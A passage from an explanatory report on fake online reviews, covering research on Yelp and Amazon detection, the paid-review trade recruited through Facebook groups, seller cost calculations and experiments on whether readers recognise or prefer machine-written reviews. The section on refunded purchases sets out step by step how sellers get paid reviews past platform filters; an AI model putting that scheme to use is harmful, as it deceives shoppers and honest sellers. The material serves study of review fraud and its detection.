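summed over all words. This is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it is zero if both groups use every word equally often. It was 0.274 for the hired workers' fakes and the honest TripAdvisor reviews, but only 0.125 for filtered and unfiltered hotel reviews with four or five stars on Yelp. The filtered reviews did overuse a few words, such as "us", "price", "feel" and "nice", which the researchers took as a sign of people trying too hard.

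But bad labels would have the same effect. If many of the filtered reviews were honest, the two groups would use similar words, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also defended the labels directly, arguing that genuine customers were unlikely to behave as the filtered reviewers did, and that Yelp wouldn't have kept using a filter for years if it didn't work. The first argument is reasonable, but it becomes circular if Yelp used that same behaviour to decide which reviews to filter. If Yelp simply filtered everyone who posted six reviews in a day, a detector trained on those decisions would find that posting six reviews in a day predicts "fakes" perfectly, whether or not those reviewers were lying. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves concluded that Yelp was probably using behaviour to filter reviews. If so, their 86% mainly measures how well their detector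 copied Yelp's filter, and catching a fake that Yelp had missed would have counted as an error.

They did try to limit this by leaving out friend counts and "useful" votes, for example, because a filtered review gets less attention and so its author gets fewer of both. But that only deals with the filter's effects on reviewers, not with the possibility that the filter was already using the five behaviours.

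Better evidence on the labels came much later. In *Reviews in motion*, Amos, Maio and Mittal (2022) returned in 2020 to the Yelp businesses in the 2012 data and looked up the reviews that were still there. Yelp now recommended 41.3% of the reviews it had filtered in 2012, and filtered only 3.9% of those it had recommended.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the 2020 decisions were all correct, and that a text detector was right about 90% of reviews, whether fake or honest. In a test with equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, it would agree with the 2012 labels only about 72% of the time:

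½ × (0.587 × 0.9 + 0.413 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.961 × 0.9 + 0.039 × 0.1) ≈ 0.72

Bad labels alone could therefore explain most of the drop. By the same calculation, even a perfect detector would agree with the 2012 labels only 77% of the time. The behavioural detectors scored 83% or more, so on this assumption they must have reproduced some of the filter's mistakes.

The assumption is generous to Yelp's later decisions, though. When Amos and colleagues checked a larger set of Chicago businesses eight times over 11 months, more than 1,200 reviews changed status at least twice, so some of the changes must have been wrong. The figures also exclude reviews that had disappeared by 2020, which may well have included the most blatant fakes.

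Amos and colleagues also found that a review's status mostly depended on its author. In 924 of 1,175 cases where a review changed status and its author had written others, all of the author's reviews ended up with the same status. One review went from filtered to recommended after its author posted three more. A review's status can change this way while its text stays the same, so a detector that uses only the text can't predict the change.

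Yelp's labels were probably poor, but they don't explain everything. The hired workers were probably also a poor stand-in for real fakers. If real fakes resembled the workers' fakes, a detector trained on the workers' fakes should still have scored about 72% on Yelp, but it scored less than 55%. Part of the reason may be that the original experiment was too easy. Its fakes came from Mechanical Turk workers and its honest reviews from experienced TripAdvisor users, so the detector may have picked up differences between those two groups that had nothing to do with lying.

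### Adding the network

By then some researchers had begun to study the connections between reviewers and products. *Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects* introduced a method called FraudEagle, which used who had reviewed what, and whether they liked it, instead of the text. In 2015 Shebuti Rayana and Leman Akoglu combined this approach with the earlier ones in a method called SpEagle.

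SpEagle uses the text, date and star rating of each review, along with the network that links reviewers to the products or businesses they reviewed. It gives every reviewer, review and product a starting level of suspicion based on text and behaviour, then spreads that suspicion along the links. For example, if an account that posts ten reviews a day praises a little-known restaurant, SpEagle rates the restaurant as more likely to have bought fake reviews. This raises suspicion of the other accounts that praised the restaurant, and then of the other places those accounts praised. The program repeats this process until the scores settle. An account that has written only one unremarkable review can therefore become suspect if suspicious accounts praised the same business.

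Rayana and Akoglu tested SpEagle on three sets of Yelp reviews, including the Chicago one. *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) reports that SpEagle, when given the correct answers for 1% of the data, had an average precision of 0.396 for Chicago and 0.348 and 0.424 for the other two. SpEagle ranks entries from most to least suspicious. At each supposed fake, precision is the share of entries up to that point that are supposed fakes, and average precision is the mean of those shares. A perfect list scores 1. In the Chicago data, Yelp had filtered 13% of the reviews, and 20% of reviewers had written at least one of them, so a list in random order would score no more than about 0.2. SpEagle scored roughly twice that, which makes its ranking useful for deciding whom to investigate first but far too inaccurate for removing reviews automatically.

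Its "correct answers" were again Yelp's decisions. In the Chicago data, according to Stony Brook University's *Dataset Information*, a filtered review counts as fake and anyone who wrote one counts as a spammer. An honest newcomer whose first review Yelp filtered is therefore labeled a spammer. The network made the method harder to evade but couldn't correct errors in the labels.

Despite the bad labels, most of these results indicate that the wording of a single review was already a poor way to recognise a fake years before a language model could write one. Text was the weakest evidence on Amazon, where the labels came from copying, and on Yelp, where they came from the filter. Once a detector had the five behavioural measures, adding every word and word pair improved its accuracy by only about two points for hotels and three for restaurants. Two of those measures, length and self-similarity,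 come from the text, but they describe an account's habits across many reviews.

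## 2015 to 2026: the trade in paid reviews and how it got past filters

Amazon once let sellers give products away in return for reviews, as long as reviewers disclosed the gift and could write what they liked. In October 2016 it banned this except through its own programme, Vine, where Amazon rather than the seller picks the reviewers. Sellers that still wanted to pay for praise had to hide the payment. A simple way was to refund a real shopper's purchase, so that the review still counted as verified.

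The best evidence on this trade comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), which tracked sellers as they recruited reviewers. Its data start in 2019, so they can't show how much of the trade the ban created. But they include a list of products whose sellers were definitely trying to buy fake reviews, which the builders of the early detectors didn't have.

### How a refunded purchase works

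The recruiting took place in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". Between late March and October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 of these groups on an average day. A typical group had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews each day, though some people and posts appeared in several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

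A seller would post a photo of a kettle, say, with a few words offering a refund. Interested members replied by private message, and the deal then went like this:

1. The seller gave the reviewer some search words instead of a link. The reviewer found the kettle on Amazon as any shopper would, and bought it.
2. The reviewer waited, usually for about ten days.
3. The reviewer posted five stars, preferably with a long text and photos.
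4. Once the review was up, the seller refunded the price, the sales tax and the PayPal fee. For about 15% of products the seller also offered a payment, which averaged $6.24.

Sellers wanted reviewers who lived in the United States and had already reviewed other products. Often the reviewer never used the product or even opened the box.

Paid reviews get past most of the checks that researchers had proposed by 2015, because the account has a history, the purchase is real and the text is new. Hollenbeck pointed out in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that these reviewers have a strong financial reason to get past Amazon's filter, so they write something that looks authentic. Real purchases also defeat the method that exposed fake hotel reviews, which relied on one site's booking requirement to keep most fakes out.

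### What happened to 1,500 products

Each week from October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the groups roughly at random and looked for the products on Amazon. They found about 1,500 products and recorded when each seller started and stopped recruiting. For these products, He and colleagues then tracked reviews, prices, search positions and sales ranks. They also tracked the reviews of 2,714 competing products.

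The products averaged 4.4 stars when their sellers first posted, slightly more than other products in the same search results. Half had at least 45 reviews, and only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. Most were cheap, with a median price of $24, and almost none came from well-known brands.

This seems to conflict with the Yelp evidence that restaurants with weak reputations post the most fake reviews. But some of those 4.4-star averages may already have included fakes from earlier campaigns that the researchers missed. The typical seller's sales had also been falling for several weeks before it started recruiting, so poor sales may prompt sellers to buy reviews even when their ratings look fine.

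Once sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews nearly doubled from about six a week. The average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, but it began to drop after two weeks and had lost most of the gain after four. Products also moved up in Amazon's search results and mostly kept their higher positions for at least two months after sellers stopped buying reviews. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20.

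The sales increase alone doesn't show that the reviews persuaded anybody. Every paid reviewer has to buy the product, and there were no more extra sales each week than extra reviews. Many sellers also bought more advertising and cut their prices slightly at the same time.

### The purge of March 2020

Amazon unintentionally provided a better test in mid-March 2020, when it suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had just started recruiting paid reviewers ended up with hardly any more reviews than before. He et al. found 74 products from such sellers and compared them with 1,307 whose sellers had started recruiting at other times.

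They measured success by Amazon's sales rank, where 1 is the best seller and a lower number is better. After recruiting began, the unlucky products' ranks got worse by about 22%, which suggests that their sales kept falling. The other products' ranks improved by about 16%. Relative to the unlucky products, their rank numbers were therefore about 31% lower:

0.84 / 1.22 ≈ 0.69

This doesn't mean they sold 31% more, because rank and sales don't move in proportion. But the comparison deals with the worst problems in the raw figures. The unlucky sellers had recruited reviewers too, so at least some of the paid purchases should cancel out. The two groups showed no significant difference in how they changed their prices, coupons or advertising. The purge also seems to have targeted reviewers rather than particular products. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened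 four weeks earlier or later, the effect disappeared.

The study is good evidence that fake reviews raise sales, but weaker evidence of how much. The unlucky group had only 74 products, which were also older and had about twice as many reviews, so the researchers had to match them with similar products from the other group. The purge also coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic in the United States, when demand soared for some products and collapsed for others. The analysis removes changes that affected every product in a given week, but not changes that happened to affect those 74.

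### When the buying stopped

One or two weeks after a seller's last Facebook recruiting post, the product's new ratings began to fall, eventually dropping below their level before the campaign. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and sales fell. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended.

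The complaints changed too. He and colleagues trained a program to tell one-star reviews written after a campaign from earlier ones for the same products. The words most typical of the later reviews included "broke", "disappoint" and "waste money", while the earlier ones were more likely to mention peculiarities of a particular product. The version with these word lists was right only 61% of the time, so the two kinds of complaint overlapped a lot.

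On the question that Dellarocas and Mayzlin raised in 2006, these results support Mayzlin's view that inferior sellers fake the most. If good sellers had been using fakes to get noticed, honest customers should have gone on to give high ratings. New products have the best justification for buying reviews, since nobody has heard of them, but they did worst.

Earlier campaigns may have inflated the starting ratings and so exaggerated the later fall. This is less likely for products under 60 days old, because there was little time for an earlier campaign. Some customers may have given one star to lower a rating they thought was too high, rather than because the product was terrible, but they had still expected something better. The one-star reviews also show that the campaigns drew in ordinary shoppers, because paid reviewers had to leave five stars to get their money back.

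### What one fake costs the seller

Suppose a kettle sells for $30 and costs $8 to make. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, set out what the seller pays for one fake review, assuming sales tax of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9%, an Amazon commission of 15% and no extra payment to the reviewer. For this kettle, the money moves as follows:

- The reviewer pays $31.97, including $1.97 in tax.
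- Amazon keeps $4.50 of the price and passes $25.50 to the seller.
- The seller refunds the reviewer's $31.97 and pays PayPal $0.93.

The seller has paid out $32.90 and received $25.50, a loss of $7.40. It has also given away a kettle that cost $8 to make, so the fake costs $15.40 in all. If p is the price and c is the cost of making one more unit, the general rule is

cost of one fake ≈ c + 0.25p

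An ordinary sale earns the seller the price minus Amazon's commission and the cost of the kettle, or 0.85p − c. Here that is $17.50. The number of extra sales that repays one fake is therefore

(c + 0.25p) / (0.85p − c)

which is about 0.9 for this kettle. A single extra sale covers the fake and leaves about $2.

The result depends heavily on how much the kettle costs to make:

| Cost to make a $30 kettle | Cost of one fake | Profit on an ordinary sale | Extra sales needed |
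|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $15.40 | $17.50 | 0.9 |
| $14 | $21.40 | $11.50 | 1.9 |
| $20 | $27.40 | $5.50 | 5.0 |

If the $20 kettle is better made, its seller needs five extra sales to recover the cost of each fake review, while the seller of the cheap kettle needs only one sale. This is another reason to expect fake reviews from sellers of poor products. One sale is a slight underestimate if the cheap kettle's seller has other costs. Storage and delivery at $5 a unit would raise the number to 1.6, while paying the reviewer an extra $6.24 instead would raise it to about 1.2.

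A seller who bought a fake one-star review of a rival's $30 kettle would pay the full $32.90, because they would get nothing back from Amazon. Some of the customers the review scared off would buy from a third seller.

A single review among dozens barely changes a rating, so even one extra sale can be hard to get. In simulations by Gandhi and colleagues, most of the products that bought fakes recovered the cost of one within a few quarters. Only about half of the products that didn't buy fakes would have done so within two years. The simulations leave out the risk of punishment and any guilt the seller might feel. They count the benefits for as long as the review stays up, so a filter can make a fake unprofitable by removing it early.

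### Why slow removal helps sellers

Amazon did find many of the fakes. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers, He and colleagues calculated, compared with 23% for competing products. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photos and longer texts than those that stayed up, so Amazon evidently didn't treat these features as signs of honesty. The verified label was about equally common in both groups, appearing on 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of the rest.

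Amazon took a median of 53 days to delete a review, and an average of more than 100. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. By the time Amazon deleted the reviews, the seller had often stopped buying them and had already had weeks of extra sales.

The 43% isn't Amazon's recall, because some of the deleted reviews may have been honest, some of the survivors were surely fake, and the researchers couldn't see fakes that Amazon blocked before publication. Even the true recall would be a poor measure of how well the filter protected shoppers, since a fake removed after three months raises recall as much as one removed in an hour.

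A rough calculation shows how delay and recall interact. Suppose that a fake brings in extra sales at a steady rate for T days, and that a filter catches a share r of fakes, each after D days. The share of the benefit that the seller keeps is

1 − r × (1 − D/T)

Suppose that each fake review of the $8 kettle costs the seller $15.40 and would bring two extra sales, worth $35 in total, over eight weeks if nobody removed it. If a filter catches 90% of fakes after 53 days, the seller still gets about 95% of that $35, or $33 per fake. If a filter catches only 60% but does so one day after they appear, the seller gets about $14 per fake and loses about a dollar on each.

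If platforms often blocked fake reviews before publication, sellers would also find it harder to recruit reviewers. Sellers usually pay only after the review appears, so a reviewer whose review was blocked might be left with an unwanted product and no refund.

Products kept their higher search positions even after Amazon deleted many of their fake reviews, and He and colleagues saw no sign that Amazon was banning the sellers or taking down their products. They suggested that Amazon move a product down the search results when it deletes the product's fake reviews, which might make buying fake reviews highly unprofitable. They couldn't tell whether Amazon was simply doing too little or was weighing the short-term profits from fake reviews against the damage to its reputation.

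Some delay in deleting paid reviews is probably unavoidable, because a paid reviewer's first review can look exactly like an honest one, and a platform that acts on weak evidence will delete more honest reviews. The evidence gets stronger when the same person later praises other products from the same Facebook group.

### Finding buyers through their reviewers

In 2021 the Canadian broadcaster CBC investigated people who reviewed businesses on Google. A pizzeria in downtown Toronto had 71 reviewers, according to an extract in infoDOCKET's *Black Market in Google Reviews Means You Can't Believe Everything You Read* (2021). Any one of their reviews might have looked genuine on its own, but 50 of the reviewers had also reviewed the same lawn care company, and 20 had apparently bought a wig from the same shop in a nearby city.

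Sellers who recruit reviewers in the same groups hire many of the same people, so their products form clusters connected by shared reviewers, even if one sells kettles and another sells dog collars. *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) uses these clusters to detect sellers who buy reviews, rather than individual fake reviews.

A rough calculation shows why this works. Amazon's home and kitchen department had 6.1 million reviewers when the researchers studied it, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If reviewers chose products at random, two products with 100 reviews each would have about a 1 in 600 chance of sharing at least one reviewer. If each product had instead bought 50 reviews from the same group of 16,000 people, the chance would be about 1 in 7. In practice, products with genuine reviews share reviewers more often than this, because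 people who buy kettles also buy toasters. But products that buy reviews from the same Facebook group probably do too, since some members will take far more offers than others.

The researchers could train the detector on products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers, whereas SpEagle, the earlier network method, had to rely on Yelp's filter for its labels. Gandhi and colleagues report that the new detector correctly classified 86% of products not used in training. Given a random product whose seller had bought reviews and a random other product, it ranked the first as more suspicious 93% of the time. This version also used text, photos and product details, so these results aren't due to the network alone. Some of its apparent mistakes may have been correct, because sellers of competing products could have bought reviews somewhere the researchers weren't looking.

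In a department with 65,000 products, wrongly flagging 14% of the honest ones would put thousands of innocent sellers under suspicion. The researchers tried a more selective method there that looked for tight clusters and didn't need known buyers for training. It picked out about 1,500 products, a little over 2% of the total. Their trained detector also classified a large share of these as likely buyers. That is encouraging, but both methods look for the same kind of connection, so they could make some of the same mistakes.

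Gandhi and colleagues later used the detector to estimate the size of the pool of paid reviewers. They labelled about 7% of 368,386 reviewers as fake because those reviewers had given five stars to more than one product suspected of buying reviews. On average, this group wrote 47% of the five-star reviews of products known to have bought fakes and 0.6% of the reviews of honest products. Part of this difference comes from the definition, which selects people who reviewed suspect products.

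A faker can get past a text detector by rewriting the review, and a chatbot now does that almost for free. To get past the network detector, the faker has to find different reviewers. Each new reviewer needs an Amazon account with a believable history and must be willing to pay upfront and wait for a refund. If sellers hired each person only once, they would soon run out of experienced reviewers, and people who join these groups for free products would have little reason to stay.

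The method has other weaknesses, though. Paid reviewers could also review popular products that nobody had asked them to review, which would connect honest sellers to the suspicious cluster. A broker with a very large pool could spread its reviewers more thinly. A seller could avoid the shared pool by putting a card in the box that offers its own customers a refund for a five-star review. A product with only a few paid reviews has few connections to find.

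Outsiders can also map the network only from what a platform makes public, and Amazon, for example, doesn't show who left a rating without text. Regulators and other outsiders usually can't get the private data they would need to check claims about fake reviews (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*). Amazon could run a network detector on much better data than researchers have.

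### Fake reviews of apps

Many apps are free, so a purchase requirement adds nothing to the cost of faking a review of them. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) studied all 40,570 apps that appeared in the top 1,500 of Apple's Chinese App Store at least once between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple had filtered out roughly 10% of these apps' 58 million reviews. The researchers used a language model to help separate manipulated reviews from those Apple had removed for other reasons, and classed 86% of the filtered reviews, or about five million, as manipulated.

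Doubling an app's manipulated five-star reviews was associated with an 11.1% improvement in its ranking within a week, or about 82 places. Doubling its manipulated one-star reviews was also associated with an improvement, of 9.2% or 68 places. If rivals posted the one-star reviews to hurt the app, the reviews seem to have had the opposite effect.

Gu and colleagues suggest that shoppers recognised the negative fakes and ignored them, while the extra reviews made the app more visible. In their text analysis, the negative fakes differed more from honest reviews than the positive fakes did. But the fakers' own downloads may have pushed the app up the rankings, since people have to download an app before they can review it. Rivals may also have chosen to attack apps that were already rising.

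After about a month the effect turned negative as Apple removed the reviews, but the full correction took up to six months. So a developer could profit for several weeks even when Apple eventually caught every fake, much as sellers did on Amazon. The study can't show the effect of fakes that Apple never caught, which may have helped for longer. Its data predate ChatGPT, so people or much simpler programs wrote these reviews.

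The effects were weaker for paid apps and for non-game apps. The researchers attribute this to people reading reviews more critically when they have more to lose from a bad choice.

### The trade in 2026

The trade has continued despite a decade of filtering. In the October 2026 report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne describes much the same market that researchers saw in 2020, with sellers on Facebook offering free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialised websites also sell fake reviews and coordinate the people or bots that post them. The customers include overseas sellers of cheap goods on Amazon and, reportedly, Canadian professional practices that want better ratings on Google. As detection has improved, brokers have found new ways to avoid it.

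Honest sellers have no good way to fight back, and Osborne warns that some will be tempted to buy reviews themselves. Dellarocas described this rat race, but now brokers also compete to supply sellers with reviews.

Osborne also thinks awareness campaigns do little good against fake reviews, whereas Knapp wanted policymakers to warn the public. They may have different benefits in mind. A warning can't teach shoppers to recognize a refunded review that looks just like an honest one, but in Knapp's model it works by making them trust all very high ratings less.

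Osborne would rather put the burden on platforms. She wants regulators to make Amazon and Google impose harsher penalties on sellers that buy reviews, such as suspensions, public warnings and lower search rankings. Facebook and other social media companies would have to block more of the search terms that lead people to the groups and check their advertisers more carefully.

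## 2017 to 2026: whether readers can recognise machine-written text and whether they prefer it

The paid reviewers that sellers recruited on Facebook wrote their own reviews, but by 2017 a program could write them. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues tested this in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017). ("Crowdturfing" means paying crowds of people to post fakes.) They trained a neural network on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews of restaurants, which took about three days on one graphics card. The network learned to predict each character from the ones before it, and wrote reviews one character at a time. A second program then swapped in food words from real reviews of the target restaurant, so that a review of an Italian restaurant wouldn't mention sushi.

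A setting called temperature controlled how predictable the text was. If the network gives each possible next character k a score o(k), it chooses that character with probability

P(k) = e^(o(k)/T) / Σ e^(o(j)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all possible characters j. At a low temperature the network nearly always picks the likeliest character, and its reviews keep repeating that the food is great. A higher temperature gives more variety and more mistakes. Readers turned out to mind repetition more than bad spelling, and the most convincing reviews came from a fairly high temperature of 0.7.

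In the main test, workers on Mechanical Turk each saw 20 reviews of a restaurant and marked any they thought were fake. Between zero and five of the 20 came from the network. The workers mostly accepted reviews as real, and at the temperature setting that fooled them best, they caught only 16.2% of the machine-written ones. Of the reviews they flagged, 40.6% were machine-written. That was better than chance, since only about 12.5% of all the reviews were machine-written.

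Yao and colleagues then asked a second group of workers to rate how useful the reviews were, from 1 to 5. The machine's reviews averaged 3.15 and the human ones 3.28. But workers rated only the reviews they believed were real, which left out the least convincing machine text. If this group flagged reviews as fake at the same rates as the first, and would have given those reviews a 1, the averages would have been about 2.8 and 3.2. So readers found the fakes nearly as useful as real reviews, but they didn't prefer them.

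The researchers also built a defence, using two more networks. They trained one on known machine-written reviews and the other on real ones, then checked which was better at predicting each character of a suspect review. They measured its success with the F-score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The defence needed samples of the attacker's machine-written text to learn from. It scored 0.98 with 120,000 samples and 0.80 with 1,000. Half of the test reviews were machine-written, a far larger share than a platform would normally see.

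Yao and colleagues thought that much better fakes would be too expensive for most attackers, because doubling the size of the attacking network made its reviews only 2.7% harder to detect but made training take more than five times as long. That expense stopped protecting platforms once technology companies trained enormous networks and let anyone use them.

### Recognition falls to chance

In *The Turing Test of Online Reviews*, Kovács (2024) tested whether people could tell human reviews from ones written by GPT-4. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* cites that study as part of the evidence that people often struggle to do so, and reports another demanding test. The researchers analysed thousands of real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, then gave ChatGPT's o1 model detailed instructions for imitating them, including slang, varied lengths and about five mistakes in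 every ten reviews. They showed 288 British adults a mix of 25 generated reviews and 25 real ones.

The participants were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fakes, because they judged about two-thirds of all the reviews to be real. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100. Those who were more confident or knew more about language models were no more accurate.

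Participants also tended to call enthusiastic reviews fake, whether or not they were. As a result, real reviews with more stars were harder to recognise as real (a correlation of −0.72), and fake reviews with more stars were easier to catch (0.75). These correlations rest on only 25 reviews of each kind, but they are strong.

This is roughly how aware readers behave in Knapp's model, where the highest ratings deserve the least trust. Distrusting high ratings didn't help in the experiment because the real reviews averaged 4.4 stars and the fakes only 3.9. It could work better on Amazon, where sellers pay for five-star reviews. But it wouldn't help readers spot a seller's fake complaint about a competitor, and participants were especially likely to believe negative fakes.

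Language models did no better than people. Seven models judged the same 50 reviews, and none scored above 50%. Grok-3 labelled every review real. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, recognised a fake in only one of 75 attempts. On average the models caught 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for people. They did better on long real reviews and worse on long fakes, so they seem to have treated length as a sign of authenticity. These were general-purpose models from early 2025, and software trained to detect AI text does better.

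Some people are also better at recognising machine-written text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people who studied or worked with language models, each in their native language. They were right 87.6% of the time across 16 collections of text in nine languages. Human writing was recognisable because it was more specific, with more names, dates, places and figures.

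But in most of these tests, the experts compared two texts side by side and knew that exactly one was human-written. Shoppers usually see a review on its own, and it's often short. The real Amazon reviews in the British study averaged about 30 words. The closest equivalent in Wang and colleagues' study is probably a set of short tweets in Arabic dialects, which an expert judged one at a time with 50.1% accuracy.

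People get better at recognising machine-written text with practice if they find out when they are wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who got no feedback picked the human passage 55.4% of the time. Those who saw the right answer after each pair picked it 65.1% of the time, and improved as they went along. Shoppers don't get this feedback, because nobody tells them which reviews were fake.

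### What readers choose when they don't know the source

The Czech participants also chose which passage in each pair was easier to read, and they picked GPT-4o's about 70% of the time. They tended to assume that a human had written the more readable passage. Participants who received no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

The most thorough evidence on quality, as distinct from ease of reading, comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and asked them to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models got the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing the source, and chose the better-written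 one or the one closer to the imitated author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

The researchers reported the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage in a share p of comparisons, the odds that it wins are p/(1 − p), and the odds that the human passage wins are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

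An even split gives 1, and anything higher favours the AI. Because of the square, a modest preference can look large. The table converts each odds ratio back into the share of comparisons that the AI passage won:

| Readers | AI version | Writing quality: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Style: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Instructions only | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
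| General | Instructions only | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Expert | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the models were given only instructions, experts strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers narrowly preferred the AI passages on quality. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training it further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human ones. The experts had disliked the earlier AI passages partly because of their clichés, which fine-tuning mostly removed. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81.

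General readers hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 when judging the quality of the first set of passages, while experts scored 0.41. The 57% is therefore a slight overall preference among people with very different tastes. The AI passages were also compared with other writers' imitations, not with the famous authors' own writing.

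Other blind comparisons have given similarly small margins. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of the retellings and asked people which version better fitted the intended style. When the source was hidden, people chose the AI version 55.3% of the time. In a *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI text. The experts recruited by Wang and colleagues split about evenly overall, but leaned strongly towards machine text when they couldn't clearly tell the source.

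This is decent evidence that ordinary readers often like AI prose at least as much as human prose. It is weaker evidence about reviews, because shoppers want facts about the product, such as whether a kettle's lid sticks, and good prose can't replace those facts. Still, shoppers are general readers, so the finding may apply to them too. Someone selling fake reviews could also fine-tune a model on real ones, and Yao and colleagues had already trained a model only on real reviews.

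### Fewer votes on Yelp and Amazon

Votes on real platforms suggest that readers like AI-written reviews less. Knight and colleagues found that reviews flagged by a detector received fewer votes, by 16.6% of a standard deviation on Yelp and 14.2% on Amazon. That is a gap of about 0.9 votes on Yelp, where the average review had 1.33, and about 4.6 on Amazon, where the average was 6.5. The percentages are small because a few very popular reviews make the standard deviations large.

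The flags came from ZeroGPT, an online service that looks for AI writing. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, ZeroGPT flagged about 1.5% of the Yelp reviews and 3% of the Amazon ones. Nearly all of these were presumably false alarms. By the summer of 2023, the figures had risen to about 2.3% and 6%. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, people had written about two-thirds of the Yelp reviews it flagged that summer and half of the Amazon ones.

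The Yelp gap is therefore suspiciously large. Flagged reviews from before ChatGPT got about as many votes as other reviews, so later reviews flagged by mistake should have too. The AI-written third would then have to account for the whole gap by losing more than two votes each, which is more than the average review receives. Part of the gap probably arose because the comparison didn't adjust for when reviews appeared, and those from 2023 had had less time to collect votes than those from 2022.

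Knight and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second comparison that deals with it. They matched nearly 5,000 Yelp reviewers who had posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, and looked at how each one's votes had changed. Leaving out some adjustments for the kind of review, their equation amounts to

change in votes = b × share flagged after − a × share flagged before + change common to everyone

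The last term accounts for newer reviews having had less time to collect votes. Comparing reviewers with themselves also removes lasting differences between good and bad writers. The effect was close to zero before ChatGPT (a) and negative afterwards (b). When the flagged share of a person's reviews rose by one standard deviation, their "useful" votes fell by 6.5% of a standard deviation.

This is better evidence of a penalty, though it has weaknesses too. Someone who starts using a chatbot may also start putting less thought into reviews. The researchers identified Yelp reviewers only by first name, last initial and place, so they will have mixed up some people. They could match fewer than 1,300 reviewers on Amazon, where the estimated fall of 3.3% wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

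In the matched Yelp data, only reviewers without an "Elite" badge, which Yelp gives to people it vets each year, had a penalty. Knight and colleagues suggest that such badges may reassure readers that a review is genuine. But in the simpler comparison, Elite reviewers had a slightly larger penalty than others, so it's not clear that the badge reduces the penalty.

### Separating the text from the supposed author

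Knight and colleagues ran three experiments to find out whether readers dislike how AI reviews are written or the idea that a machine wrote them, since votes can't show which.

In the first, they took 25 Yelp reviews that ZeroGPT hadn't flagged and had ChatGPT rewrite each one. They then showed 292 people either originals or rewrites, and attributed them either to the customer or to ChatGPT, sometimes falsely. The table gives the average differences on a seven-point scale, compared with human reviews that participants believed were human:

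| Who wrote the text | Who participants were told wrote it | Usefulness | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The customer | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| The customer | ChatGPT | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The differences in the first row are too small to distinguish from zero, so the rewriting itself did no measurable harm. The ChatGPT label did harm, and it reduced the usefulness of a real customer's text by about twice as much as that of ChatGPT's own. One possible reason is that personal details seem like lies if readers think a machine wrote them. ChatGPT was rewriting real customers' reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how readers would judge reviews that it made up.

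In the second experiment, the researchers showed 587 people only human-written reviews and described them as written by the customer, edited by ChatGPT or written by ChatGPT. Participants rated the supposed ChatGPT reviews 0.76 points less useful than those attributed to the customer, and the supposedly edited ones 0.62 points less useful. The researchers also told half of the participants that the review described a "verified in-person experience". For them the usefulness penalty disappeared, even when they thought ChatGPT had written the whole review. A small loss of perceived authenticity may have remained.

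The main results leave out people who saw the word "verified" but didn't believe that the reviewer had been there. The researchers planned this in advance, and it makes sense as a test of what happens when verification works. But it removed 86 of the 1,174 ratings, all from the verified groups and roughly one in seven of the ratings there. The main results therefore don't measure how a label would affect all of a platform's customers, including those who don't believe it.

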